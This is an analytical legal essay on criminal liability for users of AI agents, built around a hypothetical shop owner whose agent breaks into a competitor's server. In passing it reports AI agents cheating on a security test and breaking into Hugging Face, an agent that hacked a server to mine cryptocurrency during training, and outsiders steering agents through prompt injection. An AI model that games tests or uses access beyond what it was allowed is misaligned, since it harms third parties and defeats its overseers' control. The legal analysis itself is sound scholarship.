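# Automatism, diminished capacity and criminal blame for the acts of AI agents

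## Criminal acts, guilty minds and delegation to AI agents

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools, such as a web browser or stored passwords, to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. An agent that does something criminal cannot stand trial because, as Krook notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the law currently treats it as software or property. To get a conviction, a prosecutor must therefore find a human or company that did something forbidden with the state of mind the offence requires.

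English and American criminal law, which share their basic structure, developed those requirements for people who act with their own hands. A burglar climbing through a window knows that the house belongs to somebody else. A person who hands a task to an AI agent may type one sentence, go to bed and learn the next morning what the agent did. The problem is no longer hypothetical. Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, attempting to cheat on a security test, reached the internet and broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face, which surprised the people who had built them.

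Two older doctrines, automatism and diminished capacity, look promising for cases involving AI agents. Automatism is the plea that the accused had no conscious control over the bodily movements charged. In a diminished capacity case, the accused uses evidence of mental disorder to show that they lacked the guilty mind the crime requires. Both doctrines depend on the ordinary rules on the elements of a crime.

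### What a prosecutor must prove

Lawyers divide a crime into an outward part, the actus reus, and a mental part, the mens rea. The actus reus consists of the conduct, circumstances and results that the offence forbids. The mens rea is the intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence that the offence requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* uses theft in English law as an example. Someone who takes another person's property without consent commits theft only if they act dishonestly and intend the owner to lose it permanently. A diner who takes someone else's umbrella by mistake has done only the outward part. *Criminal intent and psychiatric evidence* distinguishes mens rea, which concerns legal culpability, from moral blame. Someone who kills a dying relative out of pity has the mens rea of murder, even if other people sympathise with the motive.

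The conduct must also be the accused's own. The *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have drawn on, bases liability on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or on the failure to do something the person was physically able to do. Reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep or unconsciousness do not count as voluntary. A failure to act counts only where the offence expressly covers it or another law imposes a duty to act.

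If the offence forbids a result, the prosecutor must show that the accused caused it. Philosophers disagree about whether causation is a physical fact or partly a judgement about who can fairly bear responsibility, and the disagreement matters in practice when something intervenes between the accused and the harm. Lawyers call a later event that breaks the chain of causation a superseding cause. *Operational Agency* (2026), which deals with infringement, applies this idea to AI. It argues that if a developer designs a system so that its user cannot see what it is doing, the user's failure to step in does not break the chain, because the design made that failure foreseeable. On the same argument, a malicious instruction from the user can break the chain, although the developer may still bear some liability for negligently building a tool so easy to exploit. This is a proposal about how courts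 ought to reason, and a criminal court would still require proof of mens rea.

The act and the mental state must coincide in time. A driver who runs over an enemy by accident and is delighted afterwards is not a murderer. LexisNexis' *State of mind*, a guide to English law, refers to the state of mind "at the relevant time", and *Artificial Guilt?*, an American practitioners' guide published by Just Security, refers to the state of mind at the time of the act. Delegation makes this rule hard to apply because the instruction and the forbidden event can be hours apart.

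The prosecution must prove all of this beyond reasonable doubt. In *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), the House of Lords held that, whatever the charge, "the prosecution must prove the guilt of the prisoner". The accused can stay silent until the prosecution has done so. A feeling that the user of an AI agent "must have known" falls well short of that standard.

The *Model Penal Code* sets out four mental states. A person acts with intention (the Code's word is "purpose") when they consciously aim to engage in the conduct or bring about the result. A person acts with knowledge when they are aware that a circumstance exists or that a result is practically certain to follow. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence is a gross failure to perceive such a risk when a reasonable person would have.

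Proof of a more serious mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less serious one, and where an offence specifies no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. English courts treat a consequence as intended if the accused did not want it but knew it was virtually certain, whereas the Code classes this as knowledge.

Under strict liability, the prosecutor need not prove mens rea for at least one element of the offence. Its defenders have in mind cases like health and safety rules for companies, where a fine does less damage than a prison sentence and requiring proof of a mental state would let many violators escape. Negligence is also controversial. Some writers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys would keep it out of criminal law because they think blame requires awareness. Others reply that a person who misses a risk through arrogance or indifference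 is to blame for missing it. This dispute applies directly to people who never check what their AI agents are doing.

### Three ways to answer a charge

An accused person can deny the act, by saying that somebody else did it or that "my arm moved, but I did not move it", or can admit the act and deny the mens rea, as the diner with the umbrella would. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake of fact is therefore a defence when it rules out the mental state that the offence requires. Ignorance of the criminal law itself is generally no defence, so it does not help a hacker to say that hacking seemed legal.

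The remaining course is to admit both act and mens rea and plead an excuse. Duress is the standard example. A gunman bursts into a house and threatens to shoot the householder unless she shoots a third person. She shoots, and she means to. Her plea is that nobody could reasonably have expected more of her. (Self-defence also admits act and intention, but it is a justification: the claim is that the act was right.)

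The choice of answer affects what the court has to be sure of. The act and mens rea are elements of the offence, so the court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt about either. Duress is a defence, so the court can convict without considering it if there is no evidence of it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Excuse*, excuses become relevant only after proof that the accused committed an unjustified criminal act.

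Some pleas are hard to classify. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner imagines someone who hit another person while a new medicine left him with no idea what he was doing. Gardner treats this as a denial of responsibility, which he separates from justification and excuse. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 chapter summary*, which accompanies an English criminal law textbook, instead places automatism among the ways of denying that an offence took place at all, which would leave nothing to excuse. Gardner adds that the labels matter to defendants because pleading a justification or an excuse lets them stand up for their own reasonableness. Denying responsibility means giving that up, so some defendants avoid it even when it offers the easier route to acquittal.

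### AI agents and the people who shape them

In Krook's example, an AI agent books a traveller's train ticket from Paris to London, whereas a chatbot only says which train is best. Krook compares the AI agent to an estate agent acting for a landlord, since in both cases someone delegates authority over a task. The comparison is useful up to a point, but an estate agent is a person with duties and a legally relevant kind of mind. The word "agent" can also cause confusion with the "innocent agent" of criminal law, a guiltless person whom the real offender uses to carry out the forbidden act.

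Several parties influence what an AI agent does. The developer builds the model and limits its behaviour, both through training and through standing instructions that accompany every task. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into service, and the user gives it the task. One company can fill more than one of these roles. Outsiders can also influence the AI agent through the text it reads as it works. Anyone who can put words on a web page can hide an instruction there, a technique called prompt injection, and the AI agent may follow it as though the user had typed it.

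Sometimes the behaviour does not stem from any of their instructions. Krook cites an AI agent that hacked a server to mine cryptocurrency while the Chinese company Alibaba was training it; the researchers reported that they had not asked for this in their prompts. An AI system can also delegate work internally. Some commercial tools for software developers already respond to a single instruction by creating a team of sub-agents that act without asking the user to confirm each step, according to *Operational Agency*. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, describes one task spreading across thousands of sub-agents, making it hard for any human to reconstruct the chain of decisions.

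How much this changes the legal position is debatable. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and returns some weeks later to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook lists the mens rea of both user and developer as "none" and concludes that neither is liable. "None" is plausible for a user who had no reason to expect a crime, but much less so for one who had seen the same system break the law before. Whether mens rea was present is for a court to decide on the evidence in each case.

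### The shop owner and the 3 a.m. intrusion

In a hypothetical case whose facts can be varied one at a time, a shop owner wants to know what a competitor will charge next season. One evening the owner asks an AI agent to find out, without saying how, gives it access to the web and to stored passwords, and goes to sleep. At 3 a.m., without the competitor's consent, the agent uses a password that had leaked online to enter the competitor's server and copy the price list.

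The case has five versions:

- (A) The owner had no warning sign that the AI agent might break into anything.
- (B) The AI agent did the same thing last week, and the owner dismissed the alert.
- (C) Text that someone had planted on a web page steered the AI agent to the server.
- (D) The owner typed the task during a hypoglycaemic episode, a fall in blood sugar that can cause confusion or loss of consciousness.
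- (E) The owner was psychotic and believed that the server was the shop's own.

The competitor suffers the same intrusion in every version. Versions A and B differ only in a warning. Version C adds a stranger who may be the only person who wanted the break-in. Version D bears on automatism. English lawyers call it "sane automatism" when people lose conscious control because of something "other than their mental condition", in the words of the Law Commission's *Insanity and Automatism*. Version E bears on diminished capacity, because the owner has a delusion about the fact that makes the access a crime.

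### The offence: unauthorised access to a computer

The obvious charge in both countries is unauthorised access, and the two statutes differ in ways that matter for a sleeping defendant.

The American offence is in section 1030(a)(2) of the federal *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains certain kinds of information, including any information from a "protected computer". That term covers a computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically any business server on the internet. The maximum sentence for a first offence is one year in prison, or five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A shop owner who committed the offence to get a rival's prices could therefore face five years.

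Lawyers can still argue to some extent about what "intentionally" requires the accused to have known. The charging policy in the Department of Justice's May 2022 *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* guidance limits that argument in practice. Federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time of the conduct, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. They can use evidence of security barriers, messages telling the defendant to keep out, or the defendant's own words and behaviour. The policy only guides prosecutors, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court.

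The British offence is in section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* and carries up to two years in prison. A person commits it by making a computer perform "any function with intent to secure access" to a program or data, on that machine or another, where the intended access is unauthorised. The person must know that it is unauthorised "at the time when he causes the computer to perform the function". Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control access nor consent from someone who has that right. The intent need not be directed at any particular data or machine, so an owner who had never heard of this server could still have the required intent.

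Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, the computer that performs the function can be the accused's own, and recklessness about authorisation is not enough.

An English prosecutor can therefore try to base the whole case on what the owner did that evening. Typing the request made a computer perform a function, and the offence does not require successful entry, so the dispute would be over what the owner intended and knew when typing it. The American offence is complete only when someone has accessed the computer and obtained information. That happened at 3 a.m., so an American prosecutor must explain how the owner could have committed those acts while asleep.

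The English wording raises its own difficulty, because section 1 has no provision that doing an act includes "causing an act to be done". Sections 3 and 3ZA, which cover the more serious offences of impairing computers and causing serious damage, do have one. In *DPP v Bignell* (1998) two police officers asked an operator to look something up on the police national computer for private purposes, and the court held that they had not committed the section 1 offence. The House of Lords later accepted that result on the basis that the officers might merely have asked another person to use the computer, and that the operator had acted within his authority. The shop owner's lawyer would cite this case. The prosecutor would answer that the police operator was a human being with permission to use the machine, whereas the AI agent is a program that the owner set running, and it entered with a password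 that nobody had authorised it to use.

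## Automatism and the loss of control

The shop owner was asleep at 3 a.m., when the AI agent entered the competitor's server. Sleep is a textbook example of automatism, but a court may not accept it as a defence here, because an involuntary act in law is much narrower than an event the accused did not control.

### What makes an act involuntary

English lawyers most often use the definition of automatism from the House of Lords' decision in *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961). George Bratty strangled an eighteen-year-old woman who had asked him for a lift. He told the police that "some terrible feeling" and then "a sort of a blackness" had come over him. His lawyers pleaded both insanity and automatism, but the only cause they could suggest for either was a form of epilepsy. The trial judge let the jury consider only insanity. The jury rejected that defence and convicted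 him, and the House of Lords upheld the conviction.

One of the judges, Lord Denning, described an involuntary act as one "done by the muscles without any control by the mind", such as a spasm or a reflex. He also included acts by people who are not conscious of what they are doing, such as sleepwalkers or people with concussion. He said that forgetting the act afterwards is no defence if the accused was conscious at the time, and neither is an irresistible impulse. Nor is an act involuntary merely because the person did not intend it or did not foresee its consequences. The user of an AI agent therefore could not establish automatism with the most natural defence, that they never meant it to hack anybody.

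Another of the judges, Lord Morris, said that a sleepwalker who attacks somebody should go free because the attack is not truly "the act of the person concerned". The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth, whom the Law Commission quotes, calls automatism "a denial of authorship", which goes further than denying fault.

Under *Bratty*, the defence must first point to some evidence of automatism beyond the accused's own assertion, normally medical evidence. If the suggested cause is concussion, for example, there should be evidence of a severe blow shortly beforehand. Once that evidence is before the court, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the act was voluntary.

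The *Model Penal Code* adds conduct under hypnosis to the usual examples. It also has a general category for any other bodily movement that does not come from the person's own "conscious or habitual" effort or decision. Because habitual effort counts, routine movements such as a driver's gear changes are voluntary. The Code and New York's penal law, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of terms*, both define an act as a bodily movement.

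### How much control the accused must have lost

A lorry driver crashed into cars parked on the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. An expert witness said that long journeys on straight, flat roads can produce a state of "driving without awareness", but accepted that a driver in this state can still steer and will usually return to full awareness when something significant happens on the road. The jury acquitted the driver, and the Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal whether the judge should have let the jury consider automatism. The court held in *A-G Ref (No 2 of 1992)* that the judge should not have, because automatism requires "a total destruction of voluntary control", and impaired or partial control is not enough.

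Courts had treated illness the same way. In *Watmore v Jenkins* (1962), magistrates acquitted a diabetic motorist of dangerous driving because he was having a hypoglycaemic episode at the time. The prosecution won its appeal because the evidence did not show a complete loss of control.

Claydon (2015), in *Reforming automatism and insanity*, points out that drivers may be guilty even if they had no sense that they were the ones driving, because the courts look at whether they kept some control of the vehicle. She also quotes the statement "Disinhibition is exactly not automatism" from a later ruling about a man who had taken a sedative with alcohol.

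The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, thinks that most recent authority supports the strict test but finds it unclear whether the test applies outside road traffic cases. In *Putting Voluntariness Back into Automatism*, Yeo (2001) argues that courts have wrongly focused on consciousness and should ask whether the accused was totally unable to control their actions.

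None of these tests helps a person who watches an AI agent inattentively. Suppose a user is watching a football match with the agent's activity log open on a second screen, and clicks "approve" whenever a box appears. Each click is a voluntary movement, however little thought goes into it. The user is also much like the lorry driver, because a loud enough alert would bring their attention back. What they knew when they clicked is a question of mens rea.

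The comparison with the lorry driver is weaker if the user never clicks anything, because the driver was driving the whole time and driving was the conduct charged. A user who only watches does nothing that automatism could excuse, so the prosecutor would have to rely on the original instruction, or on the user's failure to stop the AI agent if the law required the user to stop it. Inattention might then be evidence of negligent supervision.

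### External and internal causes

If the accused lost all control, an English court must next ask why. An external cause, such as a blow to the head or a prescribed drug, leads to an outright acquittal. If the cause is internal, the law usually treats it as a "disease of the mind", and the only defence left is insanity.

The M'Naghten Rules of 1843 still govern the insanity defence. The accused must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that a disease of the mind left them unaware of what they were doing or that it was wrong. The verdict is then "not guilty by reason of insanity", and the court can order detention in hospital, supervision for up to two years, or an absolute discharge. Lord Denning explained in *Bratty* that an outright acquittal would leave a person with a recurring disorder free to do the same thing again.

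Four cases that the Law Commission discusses show why the results are hard to defend. In *R v Quick* (1973) a diabetic had taken insulin and his blood sugar fell too low. The insulin was an external cause, so he could plead automatism. In *R v Hennessy* (1989) a diabetic had not taken his insulin and his blood sugar rose too high. The court attributed this to the diabetes itself, so he could plead only insanity. The courts also classified epilepsy as insanity in *R v Sullivan* (1984), and sleepwalking in *R v Burgess* (1991), even though Lord Denning had used sleepwalking as an example of automatism.

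Not all other courts have followed *Burgess*. In New South Wales, the Judicial Commission's guidance for judges, *Automatism*, still lists sleepwalking as sane automatism. English practice can also depart from the theory. Claydon describes the trial of Brian Thomas, who killed his wife while asleep. Experts for both sides agreed that his behaviour was consistent with automatism. The prosecution then stopped seeking an insanity verdict because it saw no purpose in sending him to a psychiatric hospital, and he was found not guilty.

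Under *Quick*, an external factor is one applied "to the body" of the accused, which then disrupts the working of the mind. The shop owner's AI agent did nothing to the owner's body or mind, so the owner cannot bring it within these rules by calling it an external factor.

### Plans for reform

The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability* (2013) proposed replacing both defences. A new verdict of "not criminally responsible by reason of recognised medical condition" would apply to people who, because of such a condition, wholly lacked one of three capacities: to form a rational judgement about what they were doing, to understand that it was wrong, or to control their physical acts. The conditions covered would include epilepsy, sleep disorders and diabetes, whether the accused's blood sugar was too high or too low. Courts could still order treatment or supervision without labelling the accused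 insane.

Automatism would narrow to cases where a person totally lost control for a reason other than a medical condition, and would still lead to a simple acquittal. A driver who swerves by reflex when a stone smashes the windscreen would qualify. People who were to blame for their own incapacity could use neither defence.

The proposals would also change the burden of proof. At present, a jury that thinks it 51% likely that the accused was sane must reject the insanity defence, even though it has a reasonable doubt. The accused would instead only have to produce evidence from two experts, and the prosecution would then have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

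These proposals went no further at the time. Lawyers and doctors told the Commission that the criticisms were justified but that they worked around the problems in practice. Only about 30 insanity pleas succeeded in the Crown Court each year. The Commission decided to deal first with the rules on fitness to stand trial.

The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes the insanity defence among ten new projects. According to the project page, *The defence of insanity*, the Commission will begin work "as soon as resources allow", with its 2013 paper as the starting point. The page lists no publications so far, so a court hearing the shop owner's case today would apply the old rules.

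### "It was not my act"

The shop owner's argument from automatism has three steps:

1. Criminal liability requires a voluntary act by the accused.
2. What the AI agent did at 3 a.m. was outside the owner's control.
3. The owner is therefore not liable.

The opening premise is broadly right, apart from liability for omissions. The statement about 3 a.m. may also be true. But the conclusion does not follow, because a prosecutor could base the charge on the owner's voluntary acts earlier that evening instead of the break-in. The owner typed an instruction and gave the AI agent access to stored passwords.

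The wording of the *Model Penal Code* makes this reply straightforward, because liability need only rest on conduct that "includes" a voluntary act, and the rest of the conduct can be involuntary. A man who sets a time bomb and goes to bed is asleep when it explodes, but no court would acquit him for that reason. He set the timer while awake, and the explosion is a consequence of that act.

The same distinction shows that the owner misuses the word "act". Under the Code an act is a bodily movement, and the owner made no relevant movement at 3 a.m. A sleepwalker needs the rule about movements during sleep because the sleepwalker's own hands did the damage. The break-in, by contrast, was a consequence of the owner's earlier act, so Lord Denning's remark about unforeseen consequences applies to it directly.

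This reply needs a limit, because if any earlier voluntary act were enough, the voluntary act requirement would exclude almost nobody. The owner also got out of bed voluntarily that morning, and the break-in would not have happened otherwise. Part of the limit comes from the rule that liability must be "based on" the conduct, so the prosecutor has to identify an act that caused the forbidden result and that the accused did with the required state of mind. Getting out of bed fails that test because the owner did not do it with a guilty mind about the server. Typing the instruction might pass, depending on what the owner knew.

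The objection is still fair, because it shows that the voluntary act requirement will rarely rule out liability when somebody delegates a task. Almost every user will have done something voluntary to set the AI agent going. Even where the agent starts tasks unprompted, somebody installed it and gave it its permissions. The main arguments will be about causation, the wording of the offence and mens rea.

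The owner may have a better argument about the wording of the American offence, which punishes a person who "accesses" a computer. The owner can say that typing a question about prices is not accessing a competitor's server. This also denies the act, but it is not a claim of automatism. The owner is claiming that something else accessed the server, and whether that argument succeeds depends on whether the law treats the AI agent as the owner's instrument.

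### Why the label matters

Either "I did not act" or "I did not know" can lead to the owner's acquittal for unauthorised access, but the difference between them matters for strict liability offences. In *Bratty* Lord Denning treated dangerous driving as an absolute prohibition, so a driver could not escape liability by saying truthfully that he had not meant to drive dangerously. He would still have a defence if he had been unconscious at the wheel. Automatism can therefore defeat a charge even where the prosecutor does not have to prove a mental state.

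Suppose an AI agent that manages a shop's website offers a banned product for sale, which is a strict liability offence. The owner's ignorance of the listing is no defence. But if courts treated the agent's activity as the owner's automatism, the owner would be acquitted, and any business could avoid strict liability by automating the step at which it was likely to break the rules. Health and safety law would lose much of its force. The definitions of automatism already confine it to the accused's own body, and these consequences are a strong practical reason to do so.

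The American *Model Penal Code* does not require a voluntary act or mens rea for violations, its lowest class of offences, or for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose absolute liability. Even real unconsciousness may not be a defence to these offences.

### Brain-computer interfaces

The definition of an act as a bodily movement is hard to apply when a person can affect the world without moving. A brain-computer interface records brain signals and turns them into commands for a machine, such as a wheelchair or a robotic arm. Depending on the interface, the user may imagine moving a hand, which produces a pattern the computer recognises, or concentrate on one of several flashing symbols. Passive interfaces only monitor the brain, for instance to detect lapses in attention, and require no deliberate mental effort.

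Suppose a paralysed man uses an interface to make a robotic arm hit his carer. He intends and controls the blow, but no part of his body moves, so he would go free under a literal reading of the American definitions. A court could perhaps count a prosthetic arm as part of his body, but it could hardly do the same for a machine in another building. Legislators could instead extend the definition of an act to thoughts that produce effects in the outside world. That would cover his case, but it would also allow a person to commit a crime by thinking, and criminal law has traditionally not punished thoughts.

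Thompson (2021), in *Committing Crimes with BCIs*, considers three candidates for the missing conduct: the user's neural firings, the user's mental states and the electrical activity in the device. He proposes two ways of choosing between them, modelled on legal tests for causation. One is counterfactual, like asking whether the harm would have happened but for the accused's conduct. The other is to identify the necessary parts of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. He concludes that the conduct is either the neural activity or the device's electrical activity, depending on how well the device is functionally integrated with the person.

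Thompson's problem does not arise for the shop owner, who moved their fingers to type. His conclusion is still useful because it gives a reason to sometimes treat what happens inside a machine as a person's own conduct. That reason is weak for an AI agent. A well-integrated robotic arm does what its user is trying to do from moment to moment, but the shop owner's agent found the server and picked the leaked password while the owner slept.

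The power to start a process is different from the power to steer it or to stop it. Some interfaces let the user choose a goal, such as fetching a cup, and leave the machine to work out the movements. The user starts the process without steering it, which is close to what the shop owner did. Starting it deliberately is enough for a voluntary act. The power to stop is a much weaker basis for calling a movement somebody's act, and a person who does not use it is better described as omitting to intervene. If the owner had an off switch beside the bed, the break-in would still not be something the owner did at 3 a.m.

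Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Legal Liabilities of Users of Brain-Computer Interfaces*, apply existing principles, mainly from continental European law, and find less of a gap in responsibility. They conclude that users will usually be responsible for harm even when a computer using self-learning algorithms controls the harmful event. Deploying a machine that "may foreseeably produce unforeseeable consequences" is enough for negligence or recklessness.

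This reasoning applies to AI agents more easily than Thompson's because it depends on the decision to deploy a machine, not on how close the machine is to the body. However, unauthorised access requires intention or knowledge, so a general awareness that AI agents can be unpredictable would not be enough to convict the owner in version A.

Bublitz and colleagues also describe an "epistemic gap" in which it can be impossible to tell whether the person or the interface initiated a movement. It is usually easier to distinguish a user's actions from an AI agent's, because investigators can read the user's typed instructions. Bublitz and colleagues suggest that lawmakers reconsider liability for negligence when people use interfaces to restore lost abilities. A shop owner who could have looked up the prices by hand has a weaker claim to such leniency.

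### Version D: the hypoglycaemic owner

In version D, the owner typed the task during a hypoglycaemic episode. Automatism is a serious possibility only in this version of the case, because the plea concerns the owner's own movements. It depends on the owner's condition while typing, so an episode that began after the owner had sent the instruction would make no difference.

The owner would need medical evidence of the episode and would also have to meet the requirement of a total loss of control. A clear request about a competitor's prices, followed by the steps needed to give the AI agent access to passwords, looks like purposeful behaviour. Claydon notes that judges are sceptical of claims that purposeful actions were involuntary. A prosecutor would cite *Watmore v Jenkins* and argue that an owner who could do all this was confused but still had some control. The defence would reply that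 a person can carry out familiar steps without being conscious of them, as sleepwalkers do. On these facts the prosecutor probably has the stronger argument, unless the message was garbled or the doctors were unusually firm.

If the loss of control was total, the verdict in England would depend on its cause. Insulin is an external cause, so the owner would be acquitted outright, as in *Quick*. If the blood sugar had fallen only through lack of food, the cause would be internal under the Law Commission's 2013 account of the law, and the plea would be insanity. In an American state that follows the Code, a movement during unconsciousness is not a voluntary act, so typing while unconscious could not be the basis for liability.

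The owner may not need to plead automatism. Version D includes no warning sign, so nothing suggests that even a healthy owner would have known the AI agent was going to enter a server without permission. Without that knowledge there is no offence under the *Computer Misuse Act*, and the American charge would face a similar problem. Automatism becomes important if the facts also include last week's alert from version B, or if the charge is a strict liability offence. But an owner too confused to remember the alert could still deny knowledge without having to prove a total loss of control.

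The owner's conduct before or after the loss of control can also change the answer. If the owner recovered at ten o'clock, read the AI agent's plan to use the leaked password and clicked "continue", that click would be a new voluntary act by a person who knew what was about to happen. If the owner had taken insulin and then skipped dinner despite knowing the danger, the prosecutor could argue that the loss of control was the owner's fault.

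## Prior fault and the choice to hand over control

Lawyers speak of prior fault when the accused is to blame for causing the condition they now rely on as a defence, as when someone takes insulin and then skips dinner despite knowing the danger. The Law Commission's description of automatism excludes people whose own fault caused their loss of control. A similar rule might apply to users of AI agents. The shop owner handed over the stored passwords voluntarily, and in version B had also dismissed a warning.

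Courts and legislatures use three methods to hold people liable when they caused their own loss of control. They treat an earlier act, done while the accused was still in control, as the blameworthy one, they let earlier fault substitute for the missing mens rea, or they create a separate offence of causing the dangerous condition.

### The driver who knew about his seizures

In March 1955, Emil Decina's car mounted a kerb in Buffalo, New York, and hit a group of schoolgirls, killing four. A hospital doctor testified that Decina had described feeling a jerking in his right hand, which he recognised as the warning of a convulsion, and then losing consciousness as he tried to steer to the side. He had epilepsy, and in 1954 he had lost consciousness in four or five seizures.

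The charge was killing by driving in a reckless or culpably negligent manner. In the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Decina* (1956), four judges to three held that the indictment described a crime. On the facts alleged, Decina knew that a seizure could strike at any time and that an uncontrolled car can kill, and he chose to drive anyway, with nobody beside him. The majority contrasted this with a sudden heart attack that comes without warning. (Decina still won a new trial, because the doctor should not have repeated what his patient told him.)

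Judge Desmond, dissenting, thought it contradictory to say that an unconscious man drove recklessly. He reasoned that the recklessness could only lie in driving at all, so a person with epilepsy would commit the separate offence of reckless driving every time he drove, even without an accident. Desmond listed other conditions that can make a driver lose control, from diabetes to fits of sneezing, and objected that nobody could tell which of them made it criminal to drive.

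His objection is serious for AI agents. Granting an AI agent wide permissions is a conscious choice to start something that may get out of control, as Decina's choice to drive was. But any AI agent may occasionally do something its user did not want, and if that general risk were enough, everyone who used one would be reckless. The majority's answer depends on the specific warning. Decina had already had seizures, and the equivalent user has already seen this AI agent go wrong on this kind of task.

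The court also did not have to look far back to find conduct of the kind the statute described. Decina was already driving while he was conscious, whereas the shop owner had only typed a question about prices.

### Moving the act back in time

Continental lawyers call this technique *actio libera in causa*, an act that was free in its cause although the person was not free when it happened. German law needs the doctrine because section 20 of its Criminal Code excuses people who, at the time of the act, could not understand that it was wrong or could not act on that understanding. Suppose a man decides to beat up a rival, drinks until he is no longer criminally responsible, and then attacks him. On one widely held theory, the offence begins with the drinking. The court can convict him of an intentional offence only if it finds that, while still responsible, he intended both to get into that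 state and to commit that particular offence in it. If he merely should have foreseen the violence, he can be liable only for an offence of negligence.

English law reaches a similar result in the clearest cases. In *Attorney-General for Northern Ireland v Gallagher* (1961), a man decided to kill his wife, bought a knife and a bottle of whisky, and killed her after drinking. Lord Denning said that a man who drinks for the courage to carry out such a plan cannot use his drunkenness as a defence.

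A user who switches off confirmation requests so that an AI agent can break into a competitor's server overnight has a guilty intention when changing the setting, and being asleep during the break-in is no defence. But most people switch confirmations off because clicking "approve" forty times a day is tedious. If a court looks back to the moment they changed the setting, it will find only a wish for fewer interruptions. The same goes for a user who grants access to every stored password because choosing among them is a nuisance, or who dismisses an alert without reading it. Looking back to the earlier choice therefore helps to establish a guilty mind only if the user had one at that time.

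The wording of the offence can also block the technique. In 1996 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the doctrine to drunken driving because a person who is drinking is not yet driving. The shop owner's American lawyer could argue similarly that typing a question is not yet "accessing" a server. That argument would help less in England, where the offence can consist of the typing.

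### Letting earlier fault stand in for mens rea

The defendant in *R v Bailey* (1983) was a diabetic who had taken insulin and not eaten enough. He hit a man over the head and said he had not been conscious of doing it. The trial judge told the jury that Bailey could not rely on automatism he had brought on himself. The Court of Appeal held that this was wrong but upheld the conviction.

The court's rule depends on whether the crime is one of "basic intent" or "specific intent". Recklessness is enough for a crime of basic intent, such as common assault, whereas a crime of specific intent, such as murder, requires intention. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 14 Interactive key cases* summarises *Bailey* as holding that an accused is reckless if he realises that his conduct may make him aggressive and uncontrollable, and deliberately runs that risk. He then cannot plead automatism to a crime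 of basic intent. *Defences*, a teaching guide from the Welsh exam board WJEC, explains that he can still plead it to a crime of specific intent because it would be unfair to convict someone who lacked the required mens rea.

The law is harsher on defendants who took drink or drugs. In *R v Coley* (2013), the Court of Appeal dealt with a teenager who attacked a neighbour with a knife after smoking strong cannabis. The Crown Prosecution Service cites the case for the rule that people cannot rely on automatism if they caused their involuntary state by voluntarily taking intoxicants. In such cases, courts do not ask what the particular defendant realised, because they assume everybody knows what drink and drugs can do.

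A user who was awake at the keyboard is not pleading automatism, so neither rule applies directly. A court or legislature that wanted to extend the idea to AI agents would have to decide whether using one is more like taking insulin or drinking alcohol. Taking insulin seems closer, because people use AI agents for ordinary, useful work and some know far more than others about how the agents fail. It is therefore fairer to ask what the particular user realised.

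Canada has gone furthest in testing how far earlier fault can replace the usual requirements for guilt. In 1994 its Supreme Court allowed a defence of extreme intoxication "akin to automatism", and the next year Parliament removed the defence for violent offences by adding section 33.1 to the Criminal Code. Under that section, anyone who voluntarily became that intoxicated and then attacked someone was treated as having fallen markedly below a reasonable standard of care. The prosecutor did not have to show that the danger was foreseeable.

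The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2022) summarises *R v Brown* (2022), in which the court unanimously struck the section down and restored Matthew Brown's acquittal. Brown took alcohol and magic mushrooms at a party in Calgary, lost his grip on reality, broke into a nearby house and attacked a woman, who suffered permanent injuries. He had no criminal record and no history of mental illness. The court struck the section down because it allowed a conviction without proof that the attack was voluntary, and let an intention to get intoxicated replace an intention to commit violence. In a passage reproduced on judges-juges.ca, Justice Kasirer accepted that Brown "might well be reproached" for what he took, but held that this blame could not support a conviction for aggravated assault.

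Parliament replaced the section within six weeks. Under the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2022), a person in a state of self-induced extreme intoxication still commits the violent offence if they departed markedly from a reasonable person's standard of care in taking the substance. The court must consider whether a reasonable person could have foreseen both extreme intoxication and harm to others, and anything the accused did to avoid the risk.

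Whether prosecutors can meet this test is disputed. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights' *The Defence of Extreme Intoxication Akin to Automatism* (2022) records law professor Isabel Grant's objection that violence is an uncommon response to extreme intoxication. An accused can say that intoxication never made him violent before or, if he had never been intoxicated, that he had no way of knowing it would. The government answers, in the Department of Justice Canada's *Questions and Answers*, that prosecutors need only show that the drug *could* lead to a violent loss of control, not that violence was likely.

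A recent acquittal gives Grant's objection some support. In *Case illustrates that responsibility cannot simply be inferred from horror of consequences*, Hill (2026) relies on a newspaper account of the trial of a Toronto father who attacked a seven-year-old girl during a cannabis-induced psychosis. He had used cannabis occasionally for years without such a reaction, and had bought this strong variety legally on a shop employee's recommendation. When he began to feel ill, he asked his wife to come home, took a shower and tried to lie down. The judge held that a reasonable person in his position would not have foreseen what happened.

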